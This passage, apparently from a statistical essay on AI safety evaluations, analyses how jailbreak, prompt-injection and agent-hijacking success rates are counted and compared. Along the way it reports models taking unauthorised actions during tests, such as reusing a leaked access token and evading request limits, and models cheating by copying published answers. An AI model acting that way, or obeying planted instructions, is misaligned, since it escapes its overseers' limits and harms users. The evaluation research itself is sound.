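When testers sample several responses to each prompt, they can calculate the rate of harmful answers per prompt or per response. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 (2023) reported harmful answers on 4 of 328 prompts, or 1.2%. The testers had drawn five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. If one harmful response was enough to count a prompt, between 4 and 20 of those responses were harmful, or 0.2% to 1.2%.

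The rule for combining five responses into one mark matters even more than that range suggests. Suppose a prompt counted only when at least three of its five responses were harmful. Each of the other 324 prompts could then have produced up to two harmful responses without being counted, so "4 of 328" could mean anywhere from 12 to 668 harmful responses out of 1,640, or up to 41%. A rate that high is implausible for Claude 2, but the count alone can't rule it out.

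AISI's report on a July 2026 incident has the reverse problem, with several events in one attempt. During tests on simulated networks, models took actions on the open internet that went beyond the exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, so 8% of runs had at least one. Dividing 19 by 122 gives 0.16 actions per run, which is a valid average but not the share of runs that went out of scope.

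The number of actions also depends on how investigators separate one action from the next. OpenAI (2026), in its account of the incident, attributes two of the 19 actions to GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest to another developer's models. The first of Sol's two actions includes reusing a leaked access token, trying to get around account and request limits, and registering accounts with outside services. Another investigator might have counted this as three or four actions. The number of affected runs depends less on this choice because each run has a clear beginning and end.

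A count of 2 out of 19 also doesn't show that Sol was better behaved, because that would require knowing how many of the 122 runs used Sol. The runs weren't fully separate either, since Sol found the token where another developer's agent had left it in public view.

Evaluations of conversations involve the same choice of unit. OpenAI tests Astra in long simulated conversations about mental health and reports the share of the model's messages that comply with its policies. A conversation with one harmful message among 20 replies would score 95% on that measure, but would count as a failure if the unit were the conversation. Scoring by message suits questions about how much harmful text a model produces, while scoring by conversation is closer to what matters for a person in distress, who experiences the whole conversation.

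Tasks can also overlap. SRE-Bench's 262 challenges come from only 19 programs, which the designers compiled and protected in different ways. Treating all 262 as independent gives GPT-5.6 Sol's 68.7% score a standard error of about 3 percentage points. In the extreme case where the model solves either all versions of a program or none, there are effectively only 19 tasks, and the standard error is about 11 points. The true standard error is probably between these values, and could be estimated from results broken down by program.

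### Why two attack success rates often can't be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish two problems with comparing attack success rates. The two rates may measure different quantities, in which case even perfect measurement wouldn't make them comparable, or they may measure the same quantity with different accuracy. Kaur (2026) similarly argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a change in how testers provoke the model, the scoring rule, the threat model or the sampling procedure can change the observed rate while the model stays the same.

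Nguyen and colleagues tested eight jailbreak attacks on three small open models, using the same 50 harmful requests throughout. Some attacks produced one response per request, while one called Rewriting could produce up to 25.

On the model Vicuna, Rewriting succeeded on 64% of requests and an attack called DeepInception on 32%. When the researchers limited both to five responses per request, the ranking reversed, with DeepInception rising to 66% and Rewriting falling to 16%. They caution that the limit also reduced Rewriting from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole change. They didn't repeat the full experiment to see how much the results vary.

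Equal numbers of responses don't guarantee equal effort, because an "attempt" has no standard size. Some attacks call other models to help, and one attempt can be much longer than another. For ExploitGym, OpenAI allowed each attempt two or six hours in July, but in September it limited only the number of tokens.

**Unit.** Attack success rates can count requests or responses, as the three-task example showed. Studies also choose which responses are eligible. Rewriting produced up to 25 responses per request, but only the last one from each of its five searches went forward for selection. If an earlier response was harmful and the last one wasn't, the success wasn't counted. A study that scored every response would report a rate at least as high for the same attack.

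**Stopping rule.** Some attacks stop as soon as a grader marks a response as harmful. If that grader also produces the final score, stopping early doesn't change whether the request counts as a success. If a different grader produces the final score, it may reject the response that ended the search, and the remaining attempts are never made. Attacks that stop early can look worse under a second grader than attacks that always make every attempt.

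**Grader.** One of the eight families of attacks had the highest success rate, 96.0%, when the grader only checked for refusal phrases, and the lowest, 2.7%, when a model judged whether the answer was specific and convincing. The researchers read 50 of the responses from Vicuna and found that 31 merely restated the request. Graders can disagree without either making a mistake, because "the model didn't refuse" and "the model gave useful help" are different definitions of success, but here only the second is much use for judging danger.

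The choice of requests can favor one model over another. OpenAI built a fixed set of jailbreak prompts using automated attackers that had targeted its earlier models. Astra refused more of these prompts than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did, and OpenAI notes that the older models were expected to score lower. The same bias can appear when testers keep only the tasks that a previous model failed, as OpenAI did when it filtered hacking challenges by how rarely GPT-5.3-Codex solved them. Some of those failures will have been bad luck, so even the same model would tend to do better on a second try.

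A comparison should also include a baseline without an attack. Vicuna gave harmful answers to 24% of the original requests and Llama 2 to none, as scored by Nguyen and colleagues' model grader. An attack with a 30% success rate would therefore add 6 percentage points for Vicuna and 30 for Llama 2. The baseline should use the same number of attempts as the attack, since repetition alone can produce successes.

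Better records would solve part of the problem. If two studies published the number of attempts and successes for every request, readers could calculate both means, or both any-of-k scores for any *k* that both studies reached. If the studies also kept the responses, someone could score them all with the same grader. But someone would have to run the attacks again to find out what would have happened in the attempts that an attack skipped by stopping early, or how it would have done on the other study's requests.

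## When should one success among many attempts count?

An any-of-k score can support the claim that the model can do the task at all, since a single verified success proves this. It can also support the claim that a person with *k* attempts would probably get what they want, but that also depends on the consequences of failed attempts and on whether the person can tell a good answer from a bad one.

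### Showing that a model can do something

Claude Mythos Preview took over AISI's simulated network The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. In April 2026, AISI concluded that the model is "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended business systems once it has access to the network. The seven failures don't weaken this conclusion, because it is about whether the model can succeed, not how often.

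The success must be genuine, though. In Cybench, a test of 40 hacking challenges, NIST found three cases where GPT-5 solved a challenge by looking up the answer in an online write-up, and one where OpenAI's o3 did. If one attempt in ten copies the answer and the other nine fail, the task's mean success rate rises from 0 to 10%, but its any-of-10 result changes from a failure to a success. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI warns that more capable models could cheat in ways that are harder to detect. Someone should therefore read the record of any attempt that the whole claim depends on.

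Luck can also produce a success. A model guessing at random on a four-option question has a 94% chance of getting at least one right answer in ten attempts. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), an early study of large-scale sampling, checked for this by reading some of the reasoning behind correct answers to math problems. The researchers also found a problem whose official answer was wrong.

Some tasks rule out lucky guesses by design. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes one in AISI's Zero Energy network, where the model had to recover the scrambled form of an administrator's password. That scrambled form is far too long to guess.

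One success among many attempts is informative only if luck would be very unlikely to produce it in that many attempts. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) treats any-of-k at large *k* as a test of whether a model can ever produce a correct answer. This test becomes uninformative with enough attempts, because even a model that picks words at random gives almost every text some tiny probability. With unlimited attempts, it could write anything, including instructions it never learned.

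A rare success can also be an early sign of a more dependable ability. Milletarì and Kundu point out that a gap between the mean and any-of-k means a model can find some solutions but doesn't find them consistently, and that further training can make those solutions more common. Li, Ko and colleagues tested this in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), using simulated office work such as refunds and booking changes. The open model Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of 507 tasks at least once in 20 attempts, but its mean was 52%. After training that rewarded successful attempts, the mean rose to 61%.

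### Producing a right answer and recognizing it

Suppose a model gives someone 100 answers to a question and 5 are right, so the any-of-100 result is a success. If the person has an automatic checker, such as a program that tests whether code works, they can run all 100 answers through it and keep one that passes. If they have no way to tell the answers apart, they can only pick one at random, which gives them a 5% chance of being right, no better than asking once. When a person can't recognize a success, the any-of-k score overestimates their chances.

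Many real checkers are somewhere in between, because they pass some wrong answers and reject some right ones. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives a formula for this case. Let *p* be the chance that an answer is right, *t* the chance that the checker accepts a right answer, and *f* the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The chance that the checker accepts any given answer is then s = tp + f(1 − p). If the person picks at random among the accepted answers, their chance of ending up with a right one after N attempts is

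(tp / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor is the share of accepted answers that are right, which doesn't change with N. The second is the chance that the checker accepts at least one answer, which approaches 1 as N grows. Extra attempts therefore raise the chance of success, but never above the first factor. The table applies the formula to a model that is right 5% of the time, with checkers that accept every right answer.

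| What the person can use | 10 answers | 100 answers | 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (picks at random) | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| A checker that passes 10% of wrong answers | 27% | 34% | 34% |
| A checker that passes 1% of wrong answers | 39% | 84% | 84% |
| A perfect checker (the any-of-k score) | 40% | 99% | 100% |

Even the checker that passes only 1 in 100 wrong answers leaves the person with a 16% chance of failure, however many answers they collect, because wrong answers outnumber right ones by 19 to 1. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) makes the same distinction between proof checkers, which never pass a false proof, and programmers' tests, which can pass faulty programs. It concludes that with imperfect checkers the best number of attempts is finite and low.

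Adding checkers doesn't always help, because they can make the same mistakes. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, were accepted by at least six of eight model judges. A majority vote lowers the ceiling if it increases the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a larger factor than the rate for right ones. This happened on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of science questions.

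A person without a checker can still pick the most common answer. If the 95 wrong answers in the example are all different, the 5 matching right ones win the vote, but if 20 of the wrong ones agree, the person will confidently choose a wrong answer. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) measured how much voting recovers, using published records of 256 attempts at each MATH-500 problem by Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small 2024 model.

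- A right answer appeared at least once for 88% of problems.
- The most common answer was right for 45%.
- A single attempt was right about 27% of the time.

Voting was better than taking one answer, but on 43% of the problems the model had produced a right answer that the vote didn't select. Voting had nearly stopped improving by 64 attempts. On problems where the model's most likely answer is wrong, more attempts make the vote more likely to be wrong, even as the any-of-k score rises.

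Current models would score far higher on these problems, so the size of the gap is out of date. The gap arose because voting can't select a correct answer that appears only rarely, and that is still true. Voting also needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers. Someone with 100 different sets of laboratory instructions can't pick the most common one, and testing a single set could take months.

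Some attacks work without the attacker having to recognize a successful attempt. If hidden instructions in an email make an agent send private files to a stranger, the files arrive whether or not the attacker is watching. In these cases, the any-of-k score can be a fair estimate of risk, provided the other conditions hold.

### Is one success enough, and are failures free?

One success among many attempts should count only if it is enough to cause the harm. A spammer may need thousands of convincing messages, and a long project may need every step to work, so the any-of-k score for a single message or step overstates the risk. Suppose a project has five steps, each with a 30% success rate and therefore an any-of-10 score of 97%. If someone can check each step and attempt it up to ten times, the whole project succeeds 87% of the time. If they find out only at the end whether everything worked,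 ten complete runs give them a 2.4% chance of success.

A tester may also count an outcome that does little harm as a success. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, by CAISI, an AI testing center within NIST, gives five examples of what a hijacked agent might do. They range from sending a harmless email to deleting a user's largest files and demanding a ransom. An average over the five counts the email as much as the ransom, so CAISI recommends looking at each task separately.

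Failed attempts can also do damage. In Li and colleagues' office tasks, about 10% of failed attempts, averaged over models, changed a record but left it in the wrong state. If someone lets an agent retry until it succeeds, an earlier attempt may already have canceled another customer's booking. Counting only the eventual success understates this kind of harm.

The any-of-k score also assumes that the person can keep trying after a failure. CAISI argues for repeated testing when an attacker loses little by trying again. When it made 25 attempts at each of its five hijacking tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. The model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, so the figures are out of date, but the condition still applies. If failures lead to a ban or alert a security team, the score is too high.

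A simple calculation shows how much bans can matter. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and each failure gets the person banned with probability *b*. They reach the next attempt only if they fail and avoid a ban, which has probability r = (1 − p)(1 − b). Their chance of success within *k* attempts is

p × (1 − r^k) / (1 − r)

With a success rate of 1% and no bans, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. With a 10% chance of a ban after each failure, the chance drops to 9%, and allowing more attempts makes almost no difference because hardly anybody reaches 100. Somebody who can open five accounts has a 38% chance, though, so the effect of a ban depends on how easily people can open new accounts.

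AISI's network tests barely test the risk of an attacker getting caught. The Last Ones has no active defenders and doesn't penalize models for setting off alarms. Zero Energy has automated protection on its machines, but AISI had no security team responding and had switched off the models' safeguards. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, which would give a real security team a lot of time to notice an intruder. Both Astra models' perfect scores therefore don't account for that risk.

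The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the results don't show that a model could evade a capable security team. But it also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The test could therefore overstate the danger to a company with good monitoring and understate it for one with weak defenses and no monitoring.

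Some failures can't be undone. Li and colleagues restore the original database before every attempt, because leftover changes would make the any-of-k score unreliable. That is right for the test, but a real office has only one database, where a failed attempt's changes can remain. Qwen's any-of-20 score of 89% applies when each of the twenty attempts starts with a fresh copy.

### Does the test match the real attempts?

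The number of attempts in the test has to match the number a real user would make. If each attempt at a task has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 10 attempts is 9.6%. That figure understates the risk from an attacker who can make 1,000 attempts and overstates the risk from a user who gives up after two.

Because attempts differ in size, *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* defines a score with two limits, *k* for the number of attempts and *T* for the rounds of tool use allowed in each attempt. AISI limits tokens instead. It ran Mythos Preview on The Last Ones with up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and performance was still improving at that limit, so an attacker with more money could expect to do better. AISI also notes that human guidance or better supporting software could improve the results on Zero Energy. A test without these would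 give too low a score for a well-funded group.

The number of attempts users make can also change after the test. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) sets out how a developer might argue that the risk from its model is acceptable. To predict what happens after someone publishes a working jailbreak, it assumes that users won't change how often they try. That could easily be wrong, since news of a jailbreak may encourage people who had given up to try again. An estimate based on the old number of attempts would then be too low.

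The attempts also have to differ from one another. If a service stores its first answer and returns the same text whenever the question is repeated, a hundred attempts are no more likely to succeed than one, and a score that assumes a hundred separate chances is too high. The score is too low if the tester's attempts are near-copies but a real attacker would vary theirs.

Attempts can repeat the same wording and still be independent. Bay and Yearick found the equivalent of only about 13 distinct answers among the 256 attempts at a typical problem, but each problem's success rate was almost the same across five separate sessions, as we'd expect if the attempts were independent. Attempts can also be dependent in less obvious ways, for instance when they all share a temporary fault.

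Finally, the grader must rarely mark a failure as a success. If it wrongly passes 1% of failures, a model that never succeeds would still get an any-of-100 score of 63%.

### Attackers who learn from failures

Any-of-k describes someone who makes the same kind of attempt *k* times. Feng and colleagues treat the attempts as parallel, as if the attacker sent them all before seeing any results. But real attackers can read each refusal before trying again. NIST notes that attackers continuously look for new attacks and tailor them to particular targets and defenses.

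Learning can raise the success rate from one attempt to the next. If the rate stays at 2%, ten attempts give an 18% chance of at least one success. If it starts at 2% and rises by 2 points after each failure, reaching 20% on the tenth attempt, the chance is 69%. A tester who measured only the first attempt and applied the any-of-k formula would estimate 18% in both cases.

An attacker can also use failures to decide when to change approach. Suppose each approach either always works on a given system or never does, and 30% of approaches work. Repeating one approach ten times gives a 30% chance of success, the same as trying it once, while trying ten unrelated approaches gives a 97% chance. The any-of-10 score for a single approach is correct for an attacker who keeps repeating it, but far too low for one who switches after every failure.

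CAISI and its British counterpart measured the effect of tailoring attacks to a model. The strongest existing attack hijacked Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11% of the time. The team then developed new attacks using some of the tasks, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had held back. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings that the team hadn't used to develop them. An attacker could therefore practice where failures have no consequences, then use the finished attack on the real target. Limiting attempts at the target wouldn't prevent this, because the failures would happen elsewhere.

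*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) also found large differences when it tested 15 newer commercial models with single prompts and with conversations in which the attacker could adapt. In the conversations, the attack success rate rose from 2.7% to 24.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 2.2% to 11.2% for Claude Opus 4.5, but it fell by almost 35 percentage points for Amazon's Nova Lite.

These figures don't isolate the effect of learning, because the two tests used different prompts and different amounts of effort. Even without learning, ten independent attempts, each with GPT-5.4's single-prompt success rate, would succeed at least once about 24% of the time. A fairer comparison would give both attackers the same number of messages and let only one of them read the replies.

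### When another rule fits better

For misbehavior in ordinary use, the mean is usually more informative. Suppose one model insults a user in 1 of every 10,000 conversations and another in 1 of every 100,000. Over a million conversations, both are practically certain to do it at least once, so any-of-*k* can't distinguish them. The mean can, because the expected number of insults is 100 for the first model and 10 for the second. But if a single event could be a disaster, the chance of at least one is the right quantity again, with *k* set to the number of times people will use the model.

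The mean is also suitable when an attacker gets only one try. All-of-k would be too strict, since such an attacker doesn't need the attack to work ten times in a row.

All-of-k is for cases where every attempt has to work. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an agent that rebooks flights without a person checking its work and succeeds 70% of the time. It has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, but only a 34% chance of getting three customers in a row the right flight.

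The choice of rule can change which model looks best. *Bank-World* (2026) gave three models eight attempts at each of 25 banking tasks.

| Model | Solved at least once | All-of-2 score | Solved all eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 20 of 25 | 16.4% | 1 of 25 |
| Gemini | 19 of 25 | 24.4% | 0 of 25 |
| Opus | 17 of 25 | 32.7% | 6 of 25 |

Opus ranks last by any-of-8 and first by all-of-8. The choice of *k* also matters, since Gemini beats Grok when two attempts must succeed but loses when all eight must succeed. With only 25 tasks, the differences in the first column could easily be due to chance. A bank would still have good reason to prefer the model that completed six tasks every time, at least for those six tasks.

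Li and colleagues found a similar pattern on a larger scale. Claude Opus 5 had a mean score of 66.5% and completed 47.5% of the tasks on every one of its 20 attempts (its all-of-20 score). Before the extra training, Qwen3.8-27B had an all-of-20 score of only 10.9%, despite its high any-of-20 score.

Monteuuis and colleagues tested their all-of-k rule for jailbreaks with four attacks on five open models, and had a grading model judge each result up to ten times. Requiring all ten verdicts to be "harmful" lowered attack success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with a single verdict. For one attack, PAIR, the rate fell from 96% to 80%.

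But the researchers attribute this fall entirely to randomness in the grader. When they set the grader's temperature to 0, the single-verdict and ten-verdict rates were identical. This is a good reason to distrust a single verdict from a noisy grader, but it doesn't show that the attacks themselves work only some of the time.

They also applied the rule while searching for attacks, keeping a prompt only if it succeeded ten times in a row. This raised the share of attacks that later passed all ten verdicts by 12 to 30 percentage points. Someone who wants to sell or publish a jailbreak would care about this reliability. For an attacker who needs only one harmful answer, all-of-k can be much too low. An attack that works half the time has an all-of-10 score of 0.1% and an any-of-10 score of 99.9%. Bjarnason and colleagues call all-of-k a pessimistic bound on what a model can do, which means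 it understates the risk when the ability is dangerous.

A rule that requires *at least m of k* successes covers the ground between any-of-k and all-of-k. For independent attempts, its score on a task is

Σ C(k, j) p^j (1 − p)^(k − j)

where the sum runs over *j* from *m* to *k*. With a 10% success rate and ten attempts, the chance of at least one success is 65%, of at least two 26%, and of at least three 7%. The rule fits cases where the harm needs several successes, such as breaking into three separate systems. Requiring two successes can also protect against a single grading mistake, but it hides rare abilities, so checking the one success by hand is better when that is possible.

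The result depends heavily on whether *m* is a fixed number or a fixed share of *k*. As attempts increase, the chance of at least two successes approaches 100% for any task the model can do at all. The chance of succeeding on more than half of the attempts approaches 100% if the success rate is above 50% and 0% if it is below. In Bay and Yearick's data, 88% of problems had at least one right answer, but only 20% had right answers on more than half of the attempts.

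AISI uses a similar threshold in its time horizons, which measure the length of task a model can complete by the time a human expert would need. An 80% horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports AISI's February estimate that this horizon was doubling every 4.7 months for cybersecurity tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. The 80% standard suits someone who wants to give a model a job and rely on the result. An attacker who can retry cheaply could take on much longer tasks, because a 20% success rate per attempt gives an 89% chance of at least one success in ten.

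## What changes when attempts are not independent?

A model with a 20% success rate per attempt has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts only if every task has that rate and the attempts are independent. If the model instead always succeeds on a fifth of the tasks and never on the rest, its average rate is still 20%, but ten attempts at a random task have only a 20% chance of success, the same as one attempt. The chance would also be 20% if every task had the same 20% rate but the ten attempts at each were copies of a single run.

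*Between-task spread* is variation in the per-attempt success rate from one task to another. *Within-task dependence* is any link between attempts at the same task that remains once we fix that task's success rate. Both can produce the same totals in a test, but they have different consequences for an attacker. An attacker whose ten attempts were copies of each other might succeed with a new seed, but starting again won't help if the task's success rate is zero.

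### Why spread lowers the any-of-k score

Using the average of the true success rates for tasks A, B and C gives too high an any-of-5 score, just as pooling their attempts did earlier. If the rates are 90%, 10% and 0%, putting the mean of 33% into the independence formula gives 87%, but applying the formula to each task and averaging the results gives 47%.

The formula errs in this direction whenever success rates differ. The chance that *k* attempts all fail, (1 − p)^k, is a convex function of *p* when *k* is at least 2, meaning that its graph curves upward. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average. If *m* is the mean success rate, the average chance of total failure is therefore at least (1 − m)^k, and so

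any-of-k ≤ 1 − (1 − m)^k

The two sides are equal only if every task has the same success rate. Bay and Yearick add that moving the rates further apart without changing the mean can only widen the gap. For two attempts, the gap is exactly the variance of the success rates:

any-of-2 = 1 − (1 − m)² − Var(p)

For the three tasks, that is 55.6% minus 16.2%, or 39.3% after rounding. The same variance raises the all-of-2 score from 11.1% to 27.3%, because most of the successes come from one task, which the model can solve repeatedly.

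Success rates in real tests can vary so widely between scenarios that an average describes few of them well. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) reports 50 contests between an attacking and a defending system in each of 21 scenarios, using the open model gpt-oss-20b. The attacker won more than 70% of the time in seven scenarios, 22% to 48% in five, and less than 20% in nine, including three where it never won.

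An average success rate can conceal large differences between scenarios, as the prompt injection tests in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 show. An automated attacker made 200 attempts at each scenario. With extended thinking and no extra safeguards, 0.56% of attempts succeeded in coding scenarios and 0.54% in scenarios where the model operated a graphical interface. The coding successes were spread over 13 of 40 scenarios, while the graphical interface successes all came from one scenario out of 14. If every scenario in a set had the same success rate, we would expect at least one success in about 27 of the 40 coding scenarios and 9 of the 14 graphical interface scenarios.

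The 0.54% corresponds to 15 successes in 2,800 attempts. All 15 were in one scenario, so the success rate there was 7.5%, while the other 13 scenarios had no successes in 200 attempts each. A developer would want to examine that one scenario closely, but could not tell from the average that it exists.

The mean and the any-of-k score can move in opposite directions. When Anthropic added a safeguard that checks incoming material for planted instructions, the share of attempts that succeeded against Claude Mythos 5 in coding scenarios fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11. These changes are small enough to be due to chance.

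### Published rates against the formula

The table compares published prompt-injection results with the independence formula. The first three rows come from Anthropic's card for Opus 5. The Opus 4.5 figures come from an older test reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Model | One attempt | *k* | Any-of-*k* if all tasks were alike | Any-of-*k* measured |
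|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63.0% |

Every measured score is below the formula's. For Opus 4.5 the gap is small at ten attempts and very large at a hundred. After ten failures, an attacker's chance of success averaged only about 0.65% on each further attempt, compared with 4.7% on the first. We need to know what counted as an attempt before concluding that early failures made later attempts less likely to work.

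Each attempt in these tests used a different ready-made attack rather than repeating the same one. The newer test has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, about 40 per scenario. Gray Swan and its partners collected the attacks in a competition, and the test keeps those that worked against several models. Gray Swan built the older test in a similar way. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a pool of 4,700 attacks on 44 target behaviors, with up to five for each pairing of behavior and model. People wrote all of these attacks before the tested model received any of them, without adapting them to its answers.

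If the tester picks an attack at random each time, attempts at one scenario are independent once we fix that scenario's average success rate. The gap then comes entirely from differences between scenarios. If the tester never picks the same attack twice, the attempts depend on one another, but this raises the score. If exactly one of a scenario's 40 attacks works, a tester who makes 15 picks finds it 37.5% of the time without repeats and 31.6% of the time when repeats are allowed. Avoiding repeats therefore can't explain why the measured scores are low.

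Differences in success rate between scenarios are enough on their own to reproduce the Opus 4.5 figures. If each attempt had a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of scenarios and no chance in the rest, independent attempts would give scores of 4.7%, 34.1% and 63.0% for 1, 10 and 100 attempts, almost exactly the measured values. The Opus 5 figures can be reproduced to within rounding in the same way, with a success rate of 5.4% in one of the 28 scenarios and zero in the others.

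Spread may not be the whole explanation, because the same three scores would result if all scenarios were alike but a shared fault blocked every attempt in 37% of them on the day of the test. To distinguish the two explanations, a tester would have to repeat the whole test in fresh sessions and check whether attempts fail in the same scenarios again. A gap between the measured score and the formula's result is therefore not, by itself, evidence of within-task dependence.

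A small gap between the measured success rate and the rate predicted by assuming independence isn't evidence of independence either, because learning between attempts can hide the effect of spread. In Anthropic's card for Opus 4.5, an attack on the model in coding scenarios succeeded 0.3% of the time with one attempt and 10.0% with 200, when the attacker could refine its approach between attempts. With independent attempts, the 200-attempt rate would be 45%. Refinement should have raised the measured rate and spread should have lowered it, but the size of either effect can't be determined from the two published figures.

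### The Beta-binomial model

The *Beta-binomial model* uses two numbers, α and β, to describe how success rates vary between tasks. It draws each task's success rate from a Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and can take many shapes, and treats attempts at the same task as independent. The mean rate is α/(α + β). When α and β are both large, the tasks have similar success rates, and when both are below 1, most tasks have rates close to 0% or 100%.

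The any-of-k score has a simple form under this model. After *j* failures in a row, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is α/(α + β + j), so

any-of-k = 1 − [β/(α + β)] × [(β + 1)/(α + β + 1)] × … × [(β + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1)]

The chance of success falls after each failure, even though the attempts don't affect one another, because a run of failures is evidence that the task is hard. Setting α to 0.146 and β to 4.55 reproduces GPT-5.6 Sol's scores of 3.1% and 20.0%. With those values, an attacker who has failed 14 times has a 0.8% chance of succeeding on the fifteenth attempt. For large *k*, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks as a power of *k*, much more slowly than the independence formula implies.

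A Beta distribution has two parameters, so it can usually fit two scores, and testing it requires a third. When we fit it to Opus 4.5's scores for 1 and 100 attempts, it predicts 27% for 10 attempts, well below the measured 33.6%. The two-group example fits better because it includes scenarios where attacks never work, while a Beta distribution spreads success rates along a smooth curve and puts no scenarios at exactly zero.

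### Intraclass correlation and the effective number of attempts

The *intraclass correlation* measures spread on a scale from 0 to 1:

r = Var(p) / (m(1 − m))

The coefficient *r* is the correlation between the outcomes of two attempts at the same task, pooled over all tasks. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the outcome of one attempt at a random task has variance m(1 − m), where m is the mean success rate. Two attempts at the same task are related only through that task's success rate p, so their covariance is Var(p), and *r* = Var(p) / (m(1 − m)). It is 0 if all tasks have the same success rate and 1 if the model always succeeds on some tasks and never on the others. For tasks A, B and C it is 0.73. In the Beta-binomial model it equals 1/(α + β + 1), which is about 0.18 for the values fitted to GPT-5.6 Sol.

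The intraclass correlation tells us how much extra attempts at the same tasks add to our knowledge of the mean. Bay and Yearick borrow the calculation from survey research, where ten people in one household tell a pollster less than ten people from different households. The variance of the average of *n* attempts at a random task is m(1 − m)[1 + (n − 1)r]/n. Independent attempts would give m(1 − m)/n, so the *effective number of attempts* is

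n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The effective sample size from *n* attempts at one task can't exceed 1/*r*, where *r* is the intraclass correlation, however large *n* becomes. If *r* is 0.5, a thousand attempts at one task give a less precise estimate of the mean over all tasks than single attempts at two different tasks.

This formula applies only to the precision of the mean, so using the effective number as *k* in the any-of-k formula is a mistake. The table shows both quantities for a mean success rate of 10%, using the Beta-binomial model (and its limits when *r* is 0 or 1).

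| *r* | Effective number, 10 attempts | Any-of-10 | Effective number, 100 attempts | Any-of-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 65% | 100 | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 52% | 9.2 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 26% | 2.0 | 41% |
| 1 | 1 | 10% | 1 | 10% |

In the third row, going from 10 to 100 attempts hardly changes the effective number, but the any-of-k score rises from 26% to 41%. Someone who used 2 as *k* would get 19%, less than half the correct score for 100 attempts. The extra attempts give an attacker many more chances even though they add little information about the average task.

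The limit doesn't apply to a single task's success rate either. If only task B matters, a hundred independent attempts at it count as a hundred.

### Estimates from released logs

Bay and Yearick estimated the between-task part of the variance from published records of two 2024 versions of Llama 3, which made up to 10,000 attempts per problem on two sets of math questions. The intraclass correlation ranged from 0.41 to 0.61, so 10,000 attempts at each problem gave about as much information about the mean score as two independent attempts would.

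The within-task analysis measured how much each problem's success rate varied across the five separate sessions in the MATH-500 records from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, then subtracted the variation expected from chance alone. The remaining correlation was 0.0007, with a 95% interval of 0.0005 to 0.0009. Almost all the correlation in the pooled data therefore came from some problems being harder than others.

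If r_b is the between-task part and r_w the within-task part, the total is

r = r_b + (1 − r_b) r_w

On the five-session records this gives 0.402, and measuring the total directly gave 0.401.

Even a correlation of 0.0007 can matter in a very long session. It would cap the effective number of attempts at one task at about 1,400, however many the session contains, and 10,000 attempts would estimate the task's success rate about as precisely as 1,250 independent ones. It makes little difference for the few hundred attempts of a typical test. The 0.0007 estimate comes from a small model answering math questions, with no tools, accounts or files through which one attempt could affect the next. It supports treating ordinary repeated sampling as independent, but we can't assume the same for agents.

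Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured the total correlation for agents, using 64 attempts per question. On GAIA, whose questions need reasoning and tools, the correlation ranged from 0.30 for GPT-4o on the hardest level to 0.77 for GPT-5 on the easiest. On FRAMES, whose questions need several documents to answer, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.74 across eight set-ups.

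Some researchers recommend publishing the intraclass correlation beside the accuracy as a measure of consistency, and they treat a value below 0.5 as poor reliability. But a low value can also mean that the tasks are similar in difficulty. GPT-4o answered only 6.6% of the hardest GAIA questions correctly. Because nearly all its attempts failed, its results on those questions were more consistent than GPT-5's, even though its intraclass correlation was half as large. We calculate from the published figures that the average variance within a question was 0.04 for GPT-4o and 0.09 for GPT-5.

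Small tests can also overstate the correlation. For GPT-4o on the hardest level, the estimate was 0.43 with two attempts per question and 0.30 with 64. Observed success rates vary by chance as well as by difficulty, and Mustahsan and colleagues' formula doesn't subtract the chance part. Bay and Yearick give a standard estimator that does. With *n* attempts at each task, it is

r = (B − W) / (B + (n − 1)W)

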